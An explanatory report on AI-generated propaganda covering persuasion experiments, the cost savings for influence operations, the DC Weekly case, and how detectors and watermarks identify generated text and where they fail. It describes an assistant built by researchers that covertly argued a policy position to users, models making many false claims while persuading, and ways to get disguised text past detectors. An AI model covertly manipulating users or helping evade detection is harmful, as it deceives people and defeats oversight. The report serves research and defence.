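Many of those claims were wrong. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to argue using information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt would move people by 15.9 points, but about 30% of the claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% across all conditions.

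The models' persuasiveness does not seem to have come from lying. When the researchers told one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccuracy seems to be a side effect of producing many claims quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a later set of experiments in which accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people hardly noticed the difference. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with the feeling that the other side had lied. Making false claims therefore appears neither to help nor to hurt a propagandist.

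Training for persuasion can make a small model much more effective. In the 2025 experiments, the researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and used it to choose the best of at least twelve candidates at each turn. This raised the effect of an open-weight Llama model with only 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone with enough data on past conversations could do the same.

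Comparisons between language models and people have quickly shifted in the models' favor. Chen and colleagues, using Claude models from late 2024 and early 2025, found that chatbots were about as persuasive as videos by human advocates. By August 2025 the models were ahead. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), conversations with four leading models raised the share of supporters by 20.3 points on average, compared with 13.5 points for short campaign videos. Because these studies compare conversations with videos, they cannot show how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the conversation format.

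The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues avoid this problem because the human persuaders also held text conversations. The persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Models were still more persuasive than the debaters by 4.6 points, and more persuasive than professional fundraisers by 5.9. The advantage over the debaters disappeared when the researchers made the models write as briefly and slowly as the debaters did. These limits reduced the number of checkable claims a model made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. On a platform with short posts, a model might therefore lose most of its advantage over a skilled human, although running many models would still be far cheaper than hiring many skilled people.

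Most campaigns also want people to act, and changing their opinions is only a step towards that. In the fundraising comparison, which used real money, people who had talked with Claude Opus 4.6 gave an average of 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than those who had talked with professional fundraisers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour too. But according to Hackenburg and colleagues, effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated, and the information-heavy style that works best on attitudes works less well on political action. A developer that tests only attitudes could therefore be wrong about which of its models are best at getting people to act.

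### How much of the effect lasts

About a month after the 2025 conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained. Chen and colleagues found a similar share after five weeks. Their chatbot and their video had each raised support by about 13 points for letting undocumented immigrants pay lower, in-state college fees, and about 5 points of that remained. But when they averaged the same people's answers to three related questions, more than half of the effect remained, so the share that lasts depends partly on the question.

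The effects are much smaller after several months. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people from the 2026 experiments again after five to ten months. Among those who answered, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

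These figures all come from conversations or videos. Neither the GPT-3 experiment nor the DC Weekly survey included a follow-up, so anyone estimating how long the effect of a generated article lasts has to use figures from another format. A short article may well have a smaller lasting effect than a nine-minute argument.

### People would normally scroll past

The main objection to all these experiments is that participants read or discuss whatever the researchers give them. They are paid to do so, and some surveys exclude inattentive respondents. Most participants would have scrolled past the same material on their phones. Chen and colleagues divide persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it, and point out that the usual experiment measures only acceptance.

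Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect in such a survey would remain if it ran as an advertisement that viewers could not skip. The median answer was 14%, but answers ranged from 1% to 60%. Using the lowest answer, Chen and colleagues calculated that advertising costs about $100 per persuaded voter, compared with $48 to $74 for a chatbot, whose survey effect they did not reduce. With the median answer, the same calculation gives about $7 for advertising, which makes it cheaper than the chatbot.

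People also have to be willing to talk to a chatbot. Chen and colleagues advertised a political conversation on Meta's platforms and offered a dollar for taking part. The advertisement was seen by 8,253 people and led to 73 conversations in which the user wrote at least two messages, a rate of less than 1%.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested the objection directly in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose assistant, running on Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V3.2, and had 3,160 Americans use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against the user's position on universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used an ordinary assistant and had one openly persuasive conversation about the same policy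 at the end.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month changed by about 1 point after the hidden persuasion, which is not distinguishable from zero, and by about 21 points after the open conversation.

Much of the difference came from limited exposure. The subject came up in only about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added news items and suggested topics. Exposure does not explain the whole difference, because the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations after a statistical adjustment for people who never received an argument. The assistant usually made its case in passing, with a median of 54 words on the policy per conversation, compared with 212 in the open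 conversation. A headline glimpsed in a feed is probably more like the passing mention than the longer argument.

Velez and colleagues tested a chatbot, so their result does not transfer directly to articles, and their chatbot was deliberately restrained. Still, the result is good evidence that an effect that is large in a survey can be very small in ordinary use.

### Whether targeting and repetition could make up for it

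One reply to this objection is that a real campaign, unlike a survey with one message, can choose its audience, adapt the text to each person and repeat the message for months. Language models make the last two much cheaper.

Tailoring text to each reader has made it only slightly more persuasive so far. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models information about each person's views and background, or trained them on such information. This increased the shift in opinion by 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point. Choosing the audience may matter more. People who initially disagreed with the model's position moved by 15.2 points on average, compared with 9.4 for everyone, partly because they had more room to move. But they may be the least likely to read an article arguing for that position.

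The argument that repetition makes propaganda more persuasive is stronger, at least in principle. Goldstein and colleagues argue that their experiment may understate the risk because people read only one article, and they cite psychological research in which repeated exposure made false claims seem more accurate. A campaign can also repeat a message in different words. In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT to paraphrase copied messages from two American disinformation campaigns, changing the wording but keeping the meaning.

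The eight-week experiment offers some evidence against a large benefit from repetition. Its weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect. Velez and colleagues also compared users whose earlier conversations suggested many chances to raise the subject with users whose conversations suggested few. The first group had more than twice as many persuasive conversations (1.87 on average, compared with 0.78), but their opinions changed no more than the second group's. However, even the first group averaged only about two brief mentions in eight weeks. The experiment therefore cannot rule out a larger effect on someone who follows a dozen fake accounts and might meet the same claim every day, apparently from different people.

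### From views to changed opinions

The different findings can be combined in a short calculation:

changed opinions = views × share who read the article × effect on readers × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose that a generated article gets 50,000 views. All the numbers in this example are invented. A fifth of the viewers read it to the end, reading it raises the share who agree with its thesis by 10 points, and a third of that effect is left a month later:

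- 50,000 × 0.20 = 10,000 readers
- 10,000 × 0.10 = 1,000 additional people who agree right after reading
- 1,000 × 1/3 ≈ 330 additional people who still agree a month later

The calculation leaves about 330 changed opinions from 50,000 views, or one for every 150. This is a net figure, so if some readers react against the article, the total number who change their minds in either direction is higher. The calculation also counts every view as a different person, which overestimates the effect if the same people return or some views come from automated accounts. The effect must be expressed as a share of people, so the formula can't use an average shift, such as 10 points on a 0 to 100 scale.

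Replacing one invented number at a time with a measured one shows how uncertain the result is. Using the 19.1 points that Goldstein and colleagues found for GPT-3 gives about 640 changed opinions. Using the seventh of the effect that remained after a median of ten months in the 2026 follow-up gives about 140. The experts' 14% could also replace the fifth who read to the end, giving about 230. Applying both the 14% and the fifth would probably count some of the same inattention twice, and the experts were judging a video that people could not skip.

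An article's reach can affect how many opinions it changes far more than the quality of its writing. Editing GPT-3's prompt raised its effect from 19.1 to 22.0 points, which would add about 15% to the number of changed opinions. An article that gets a hundred times as many views changes a hundred times as many opinions, if its readers are otherwise similar. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve at scale, since most people will go on consuming little political news however much of it AI produces.

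A person could have written the article, so the 330 changed opinions are not all due to the language model. If the original propaganda had reached the same 10,000 readers, its 23-point effect would have left about 770 changed opinions after a month, compared with 640 for GPT-3's unedited version.

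## Estimating what a model adds to a disinformation campaign

Propagandists can write articles without a language model, so a model's contribution is the difference between a campaign that uses it and the same campaign without it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls this difference uplift. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines uplift as how much more harm people caused with AI than they would have caused without it, and assesses it by an operation's speed, scale and depth. The definition comes from a chapter on hacking, but it also works for propaganda.

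### The tasks of a campaign

A campaign involves at least six kinds of work, and a model helps with some of them much more than others.

| Task | What a language model changes |
|---|---|
| Choosing themes | Faster planning and sorting of source material |
| Writing | Much cheaper, and better where the human writers are poor |
| Translating | Much cheaper, and possible in languages nobody on the staff speaks |
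| Running accounts | Some routine work is faster, but platforms can still close the accounts |
| Distributing | Little direct help |
| Reporting to superiors | Faster, with no direct effect on the public |

Operators use models for a fair amount of ordinary office work. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) reports that Iranian state propagandists had Claude draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an operation in which the operators asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and used it to format data for worksheets and polish their work reports. Better work reports may help an operation keep its funding even if its posts persuade nobody.

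The gain from translation may be larger than any saving on wages. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a safety test for language models, notes that current models can write posts ready for social media in dozens of languages at little extra cost. Without a model, an operator who could never have hired writers in all those languages would have run no campaign in most of them.

According to OpenAI's Ben Nimmo, AI helps operators produce more text and translate it better, but does not solve their main problem, which is getting the text in front of people in a credible way (Michigan Public, 2024).

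### The Middlebury test of 2019

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, one of OpenAI's partners in the GPT-2 release, studied whether GPT-2 could write text for extremist groups. They fine-tuned it on four bodies of extremist text and checked whether the output was consistent with the relevant ideology. They used two proxies for consistency: whether the output used the terms that distinguish that ideology's writing, and whether its topics formed the expected clusters. The fine-tuned models generally produced text that matched their ideology.

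Both proxies are fairly easy to satisfy. A text can contain all the right terms and topics while contradicting itself in every paragraph. A model that only copied passages from its training texts would also score very well, although it would give an extremist group nothing new. Neither proxy involves readers, so the test cannot show whether the text would persuade or recruit anyone.

The test did show that people outside OpenAI could adapt GPT-2 to an ideology. How much this would help a propagandist also depends on how many of the outputs they would accept and how long it would take to find them.

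### What a usable post costs

Both quantities appear in a simple formula for the cost of generated text that a person checks before posting:

cost per usable post = (cost of generating a post + cost of reviewing it) ÷ share of posts accepted

Suppose that a writer earns $10 an hour and writes 10 posts in that time, so each post costs $1. A reviewer on the same wage checks 60 generated posts an hour, at about $0.167 each, and accepts half of them. For the cost of generation, take $0.0024 per post, which is what a post of 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) cost with GPT-4 at 2023 prices. A usable post then costs

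($0.0024 + $0.167) ÷ 0.5 ≈ $0.34.

The wage and the speeds are invented, but the example is useful for seeing which numbers matter.

| How the operator produces posts | Cost per usable post |
|---|---|
| A person writes every post | $1.00 |
| A reviewer accepts one generated post in ten | $1.69 |
| A reviewer accepts half | $0.34 |
| A reviewer accepts all | $0.17 |
| Nobody reviews, and the operator publishes everything | $0.0024 |

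Almost all the cost of reviewed posts is the reviewer's time, so making generation cheaper saves little. The model saves money as long as the reviewer accepts more than about 17% of its posts. To remove that saving, a developer would have to train the model to refuse about five in six requests, or more because a reviewer can recognise a refusal quickly.

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, made the same calculation with ranges instead of single numbers. He took wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and outputs of 5 to 25 posts an hour from job advertisements and press reports, mostly about the Internet Research Agency and a Russian outfit apparently linked to it. The average cost of a human-written post came to $0.44. He assumed that people review posts 2 to 10 times as fast as they write them, then drew 10,000 random combinations of values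 from these ranges.

On average, the model became cheaper than human writers once 25% of its posts were usable, with 95% of the estimates between 12% and 51%. If 75% were usable, an operator would save about two thirds of the cost of writing. For a campaign of ten million posts, the saving would be about $3 million, with a plausible range of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

The break-even point depends almost entirely on how much faster reviewing is than writing, and the estimate of that speed difference is one of the weaker ones. Musser based it on studies of programmers using AI to complete code. Checking code is a different task from judging whether a post sounds like an angry voter in Ohio, and nobody has published timings from a propaganda office.

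Still, the conclusion that models save money on writing seems well supported. Musser notes that 89% of the GPT-3 articles in the persuasion experiment by Goldstein and colleagues made the intended claim. Making the intended claim is a low standard for "usable", but 89% is far above the break-even point, and GPT-3 dates from 2020.

Better models can add only a little more to this saving, because going from 89% usable posts to 100% lowers the cost by 11%. The cost would fall much further if operators trusted a model enough to stop reviewing its work. In the example, unreviewed posts would be about 70 times cheaper than the cheapest reviewed ones. In 2023, Musser considered full automation unlikely for most campaigns, except those that aim only to distract. Models have since improved enough that more operators may be willing to try it.

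An operator can also spend some of the saving on quality. Keeping only the best of every three posts raises the cost in the example to $0.51 per post, still about half the price of a human-written one. Goldstein and colleagues found that curating GPT-3's output made it more persuasive.

### Who gains from cheaper writing

Three million dollars is not much for a government, and a state willing to run a campaign of more than ten million tweets could probably have paid the writers. Using data that Twitter published on campaigns it had removed, Musser estimated that only Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had posted that many by the end of 2021, although the data had long gaps.

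The saving matters more to private companies that sell influence operations, because they can keep it as profit or lower their prices. Musser cites public contracts showing that states paid such firms at least $60 million between January 2019 and November 2020. C. Shawn Eib, head of investigations at the disinformation detection firm Alethea, says in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that generative AI has lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to offer these services.

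In 2019, Jeremy Howard expected a foreign government to train its own copy of GPT-2. Musser calculated that this would rarely be worth the money once people can download a reasonably good model and adapt it cheaply. In his example, training a GPT-3-sized model for $4.6 million pays off only after about 410 million posts. He cites an estimate that the Chinese government fabricates 448 million comments a year, but many separate officials write them, so no single office would recover the cost.

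Propagandists may also ignore a possible saving. Musser points out that Russian operations made little use of deepfakes (fabricated images and video) for years after the technology existed, and that a department has little reason to replace its staff if its status depends on their number.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers only the cost of producing text. An operator also has to obtain accounts, keep platforms from closing them and find an audience. Musser acknowledges that maintaining the accounts often costs more than writing the posts.

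One of his sources put the Internet Research Agency's 2014 budget at about $10 million, with half set aside for cash payments, probably salaries. As a rough upper limit on the total saving, if every employee had only written posts, cutting the cost of writing by two thirds would have cut the whole budget by one third. If writing took only a fifth of the budget, the cut would have been about 13%. The operator could spend the savings on distribution, so a model that only writes posts might still help a campaign reach more people.

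The figures for human writers are also less certain than the $0.44 suggests. Williams and colleagues report that a team of 400 people at the same agency produced almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at the height of the 2016 US election campaign. That is about 2.5 pieces per person per week, whereas Musser's sources imply at least 5 posts an hour. At the middle of his wage range and 40 hours a week, each piece would have cost nearly $90. The two sets of figures cannot describe the same work. Many of the 400 probably did other jobs or wrote for other audiences, and a blog post or a meme takes longer than a comment. But if even part of the gap is real, most of the agency's labour went into something other than writing, and a model that only writes would have saved it much less than the formula implies.

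### A propaganda site before and after AI

DC Weekly, the Russian-linked site that posed as an American news outlet, provides a check on these estimates because outsiders can identify when its operators began using AI. On 20 September 2023, the site's articles stopped being word-for-word copies, and one published that day included a note saying OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Wack and colleagues collected nearly every article the site had published and analysed the 22,889 from April to November 2023.

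After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Wack and colleagues kept this comparison cautious by using earlier, busier months as the baseline, because output had dropped in the two months before the change.

The site's operators had been copying articles and had hardly any writing to pay for, so the increase did not come from saving writers' wages. Copying is even cheaper than generating articles, but it limited them to sites that already had the slant they wanted. With a model, they could take a story from Fox News or a Russian-language state outlet, translate it if necessary and add the slant. Leaked notes in the articles show that they also had the model score source stories for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to use. The cost formula misses this kind of gain because it assumes that the alternative to a model is a paid writer.

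Wack and colleagues also report that the range of topics widened. They modeled each article as a mixture of 28 topics and calculated the mixture's entropy, which is zero for an article about a single topic and rises as the article divides more evenly among several. The average entropy rose by 55%, from 0.29 to 0.45, although they call this almost a doubling.

This is weaker evidence of breadth than it seems, because the average entropy of individual articles measures how mixed each article is and is a poor guide to how much the articles differ from one another. A site that published 28 articles, each entirely about a different topic, would score zero. The wider choice of sources is stronger evidence, as is a separate test in which a language model scored articles from June and October for whether they mentioned certain subjects. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61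 to 0.83 for crime. Both increases remained sizeable after the researchers adjusted for coverage of Ukraine and of Israel, which Hamas attacked that October.

The rewritten articles were about as persuasive as the copied ones, and readers' ratings of the site's credibility differed by only 0.012 between the two periods, on a scale from 0 to 1.

This evidence comes from one site, with no similar site that continued without AI for comparison. Wack and colleagues say they cannot rule out that something else changed in the operation at the same time. If the operators also hired more people that September, for example, part of the increase would be due to them. Nobody outside the operation knows its staff or budget, so the study cannot show what the extra articles cost.

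Publishing more articles also does not necessarily make disinformation more effective. Most of the site's articles probably served to make it look like a real newspaper, while the operators used the site to launder just over a dozen carefully invented stories. One of these, about yachts supposedly bought by Ukraine's president, spread to tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress. In this kind of operation, the model's main contribution may be to make the site that carries a few lies look credible, and its articles would not have to change anyone's mind. Jackson and Hendrix (2026) write in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, introducing an interview with two of Wack's co-authors, that Russian operations now rarely try to change what people believe and instead try to change what they talk about.

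### Evidence from 2026

Newer studies cover more material but are worse at isolating the effect of AI. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examines a network of news-style sites connected to the Russian campaign Storm-1516. The researchers had the operators' leaked checklist for rewriting articles, and looked for its effects by comparing the network's articles with ordinary press articles. The propaganda scored lower for objectivity (0.55 against 0.74) and contained fewer quotations. Its tone was also more negative, and became more so over time.

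The propaganda was also surprisingly repetitive. Even after the researchers removed duplicates, nearly 10% of the propaganda articles shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% of press articles. A model can reword a story each time for almost nothing, but these operators evidently did not make full use of that ability. An estimate based on what a model can do may therefore overstate what a campaign gets from it.

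*Amplification to Synthesis* (2026) compared campaign data from 2016 and 2024. The 2016 material relied on mass repetition, while the 2024 material was more varied in wording and more narrowly targeted. This change would be expected if operators had started using language models, but the researchers stress that they have not shown AI to be the cause. Operators could have changed their methods over those eight years for many other reasons, including platforms getting better at catching copied posts.

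To separate the model's effect from such changes, researchers would need to compare several sites that adopted AI at different times with similar sites that did not. They cannot use the copies of DC Weekly that appeared in the months after its exposure, because those sites used AI from the start.

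## Telling generated text from human text

DC Weekly's operators left notes about their model in the articles they published, but few propagandists do. Without such notes or access to the developer's records, an investigator often has only the wording to examine. Untrained readers do little better than guessing when they try to identify generated text, so investigators rely mostly on software.

### How detectors work

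The simplest detectors count words. A program counts how often each word and each pair of neighbouring words occurs in thousands of human-written and generated texts, then weights each by how typical it is of generated text. To classify a new text, the program adds up the weights of the words and pairs in it. OpenAI tried this on GPT-2 in 2019, in a test where guessing would have scored 50%. The detector was right 88% of the time with the smallest version of the model, but only 74% of the time with the largest. Larger models use words in proportions closer to those in human writing, so word counts are less useful for detecting their text.

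Other detectors use a language model to score a text that it may not have written. The program moves through the text and records the probability that the model assigned to each word before seeing it. Generated text usually scores as more probable, because models mostly pick likely words and people pick unlikely ones more often. Researchers often summarise the score as perplexity:

perplexity = 1 ÷ geometric mean of the words' probabilities

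If four words have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the geometric mean of those probabilities is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the words are as hard to predict as a choice among four equally likely words.

Low perplexity suggests that a model wrote the text, but a person writing plainly about a familiar subject can produce it too. Some detectors therefore use other measures as well. *AEyeDE* (2026), a paper on a newer detector, describes several. One is each word's rank in the model's list of candidates. Another is whether small changes to the wording make the text less probable, as they tend to when a model wrote it. A third is the degree to which related models agree about the text.

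OpenAI's best detector in 2019 had a 95% detection rate. To build it, OpenAI fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model designed for analysing text rather than writing it, to distinguish the full GPT-2's output from the web pages GPT-2 had learned from. Such a classifier processes words in context, so it can use patterns of phrasing that word counts miss.

That figure depends on the conditions of the test. Accuracy passed 90% only when texts reached about 70 words, which is longer than many social media posts. It also varied with the sampling method, the rule the model uses to pick among likely next words. A rule that keeps to the top few candidates leaves a different pattern from one that allows rarer words, and a detector trained on only one of these patterns may miss the other. OpenAI got more reliable results by training the detector on text from several sampling methods. Fine-tuning GPT-2 also changed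 accuracy, because it shifts the model's vocabulary and style away from the examples used to train the detector. A propagandist might fine-tune a model just to get the right political voice and unintentionally make its text harder to detect.

### Why 95% was too low

OpenAI wanted its detector used alongside human judgment, public education and metadata (information about a text other than its words, such as which account posted it). One good reason is that a detector with 95% accuracy can be wrong about most of the texts it flags.

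Suppose investigators run 10,000 news articles through a detector, and a model wrote 1% of them (the base rate). The detector catches 95% of the generated articles and wrongly labels 5% of the human-written ones as generated (the false positive rate).

- Generated articles: 100 × 0.95 = 95 correct flags
- Human-written articles: 9,900 × 0.05 = 495 false alarms
- Share of flags that are right: 95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 16%

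About five out of six flagged articles were written by people. False alarms outnumber correct flags because there are 99 human-written articles for every generated one. Catching all 100 generated articles would barely help, since only 17% of flags would then be correct. Reducing the false positive rate helps much more, and so does searching where generated text is more common. The table shows the share of flags that are correct for a detector that catches 95% of generated text.

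| Base rate | 5% false positives | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 49% | 91% |
| 10% | 68% | 91% | 99% |
| 25% | 86% | 97% | 99.7% |

The user of a detector can usually choose its false positive rate, within limits. The detector gives each text a score, and the user sets a threshold above which a text counts as generated. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more generated text. To get a false positive rate of 1%, the user scores a large set of texts known to be human and sets the threshold so that only 1% of them exceed it. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) describes doing this with scientific abstracts.

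Because the threshold depends only on human writing, the false positive rate stays the same when developers release new models, as long as the detector keeps checking the same kind of human text. The share of generated text it catches can change with every release, so an old accuracy figure is a poor guide to the detector's current performance.

### Many posts from one network

Influence operations publish hundreds or thousands of posts, so an investigator can usually judge many together. The Middlebury researchers argued in 2019 that even a detector with low accuracy on generated text can give experts reasonable suspicion that someone is using a model.

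Suppose a detector's threshold is set so high that it catches only 2% of generated posts but wrongly flags just 0.01% of human-written ones. Investigators run it on 1,000 posts from one network of accounts.

- If a model wrote the posts, they can expect 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 flags.
- If people wrote the posts, they can expect 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1 flags.

The detector misses 98% of what it is looking for, yet it separates the two cases very well. Twenty flags would be practically impossible in a human-written network if the errors were independent of one another. Even three or more flags would appear in only about one such network in 6,500. (Exactly three would also be far too few if a model had written everything. They would fit better with a network that had used a model for about 150 of its posts.)

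The weak point is the assumption that errors are independent. A false positive rate of 0.01% is an average over many writers, and the detector may make all its mistakes on a few of them. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 2% of the texts by one writer in 200, because of that writer's style, and never flags anyone else. The average is still 0.01%, but a network written by one of these people would also produce about 20 flags.

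A generated network is then only 200 times as likely to get 20 flags as a human network picked at random. A single flag on one post is equally strong evidence, since 2% divided by 0.01% is also 200. The other 19 flags therefore add nothing. If a model wrote the posts of one network in 100, about a third of the networks with 20 flags would be human.

Real detectors make errors in clusters. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* describes a test in which detectors labelled more than half of the essays by non-native English students as generated. This matters for investigating influence operations, many of which employ people who write in a foreign language. Investigators might mistake human propaganda for a model's work because of the same language errors that once helped them identify it as foreign.

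The language of a text can matter even more than the writer's fluency. According to *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a detector publicly available on Hugging Face flagged 81.4% of human-written passages in Kazakh and generally gave human text higher scores than generated text. Even hundreds of flags from this detector on a network of Kazakh accounts would not be evidence that the posts were generated.

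The best safeguard is to measure the false positive rate on comparable human writing, ideally older posts by the same people. If the detector flags 2% of a network's posts from 2018, then 20 flags per 1,000 recent posts are no reason for suspicion. A second detector can help, but only if it makes different mistakes. Two detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of human texts will both flag about 0.01% if their errors are unrelated, and nearly 1% if they misjudge mostly the same texts. For this reason, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, did not count the commercial detector Pangram 4 as an independent check on a free version by the same company.

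### Current detectors

The best commercial detectors are now far more accurate than OpenAI's was in 2019. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors and a RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-2's output. They used 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020 and a matching set from each of four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. The results for the 300 news articles are below. The last column averages the four models.

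| Detector | Human-written news wrongly flagged | Generated news missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.08% | 0.2% |
| Originality.ai | 0.26% | 0.4% |
| GPTZero | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| RoBERTa trained on GPT-2 | 78% | 10% |

The RoBERTa classifier flagged most of the news as generated, whether a person or a model had written it. So although this kind of detector reached 95% on GPT-2, it is nearly useless for news written by models from 2025. People can still download and use one.

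The commercial results probably overstate the detectors' accuracy somewhat. Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's threshold to give the best result on the same passages they were testing, which someone checking unfamiliar text cannot do. Pangram's 0.08% error rate also seems to come from a single mistake. The 300 human articles were each scored against four models, which gives 1,200 judgments, and one mistake in 1,200 is 0.08%.

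Epoch AI, a research group, avoided the problem with thresholds by using each detector's default verdict. It tested the versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages of about 500 words each, which 99 authors had published before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction, so the errors again clustered in one kind of writing. All three caught at least 99% of the passages that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from a plain prompt. People can get some generated text past any of these detectors by disguising it, and the detectors missed between 10% and 18% of the disguised passages in Epoch AI's test.

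Even with zero errors in 495 passages, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 0.6% if the passages were independent. It could be higher still, because each author contributed five passages, so they were not fully independent. If 1% of articles were generated, and a detector caught 95% of those but also flagged 0.6% of the human-written ones, about 62% of the articles it flagged would be generated. That is accurate enough for choosing which articles to investigate, but not for accusing anyone.

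Detectors are less accurate when a text is partly human. Pangram and GPTZero can label a text "mixed", and anyone using them has to decide whether that counts as generated. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) checked both detectors on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. False positives were rare when the researchers counted only the "AI" label, but GPTZero's became about ten times as common when they also counted "mixed" labels and accepted less confident verdicts.

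*'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) argues that the same detector can do well by one definition of AI text and badly by another. Some people want to find any involvement of AI, and others only text that a model mostly wrote. The paper reports high false positive rates even for Pangram, especially under definitions that do not depend on who first produced the text. It recommends building and testing detectors for particular uses. Tests on essays and newspaper articles are therefore of limited help in estimating how a detector would perform on short political posts.

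### Watermarks

All these detectors look for traces that a model leaves by accident, but a developer can also add a trace on purpose, called a watermark. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind system that changes only how the model picks each word from its list of candidates. It requires no retraining, and the detector can check a text without running the model.

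Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) describes how the watermark is added. The model calculates the probability of each possible next token as usual. A secret key, combined with the last few words of the text, then determines which candidates count as matches, and the system favours those. For example, it might pick "solid" where "strong" would also do. The watermark has no effect where only one continuation makes sense, as in the title of Newton's most famous work. Someone with the key can later count the matches, but the text looks ordinary to other readers.

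In Every's example, 8 of the 55 words in a paragraph could have been replaced by another word. Seven of the eight match the key in the watermarked version, compared with four in ordinary text. If half of such words match by chance, ordinary text would produce seven or more matches out of eight about 3.5% of the time, far too often for a reliable test. The probability of at least 35 matches out of 40, the same proportion, would be below one in a million. At Every's rate, a text would need about 275 words to contain 40 such words. Anthropic has not published its actual settings, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they show why watermarks work poorly on short texts. The European Union's code of practice excludes texts of fewer than 200 tokens, according to United Nations University.

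Watermarks have an important advantage over other detectors because the key is unrelated to anyone's style, so a non-native speaker's sentences should match it no more often than a novelist's. Errors should therefore cluster much less by author, which makes the Middlebury argument safer. Copied text is an exception, because a slogan that happens to match the key will match it again in every post that repeats it.

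Developers have only recently begun to use text watermarks widely. Google has watermarked text from Gemini since 2024, according to the publication Every. The EU's AI Act now requires developers to make generated text identifiable by machine, and in August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude models would watermark their text worldwide. OpenAI followed in October with a watermark for text from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in the EU. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. The company's tests showed that editing can weaken the mark, Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*.

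A missing watermark is only weak evidence that a person wrote a text. The text may be too short to carry a detectable watermark, someone may have edited or translated it, or it may come from a model without a watermark. A detection key also finds only text from models that use that key. Users can run open-weight models on their own computers, so the developer cannot ensure that the output is watermarked. An operator who wants to avoid watermarks can choose such a model, and most watermarked text will probably come from the honest majority of users.

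Limited access to the keys also makes watermarks harder to check. Anthropic offers detection of Claude's watermark only as a private preview for eligible organisations, such as regulators, law enforcement, media and fact-checkers. This makes it harder for propagandists to test their text against the detector, but it also prevents most outside researchers from using it.

### Experienced readers

People who write with language models every day can be very good at recognising generated text. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelancers to read generated articles and non-fiction articles from publications such as the New York Times and National Geographic. The generated articles had the same titles as the published ones and similar lengths, so readers could not rely on the topic.

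Four readers who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, caught 57% of the generated articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, yet they rated their certainty at 4.03 out of 5 on average. Five readers who often used models for writing caught 93% and wrongly flagged about 3%. They had received no training for the task and no feedback on their answers.

These five went on to read 300 articles in all, half of them written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or OpenAI's o1-pro. Their majority verdict was wrong once, on a generated article they judged to be human-written. The detector Pangram was about as accurate, and the other detectors tested were less accurate.

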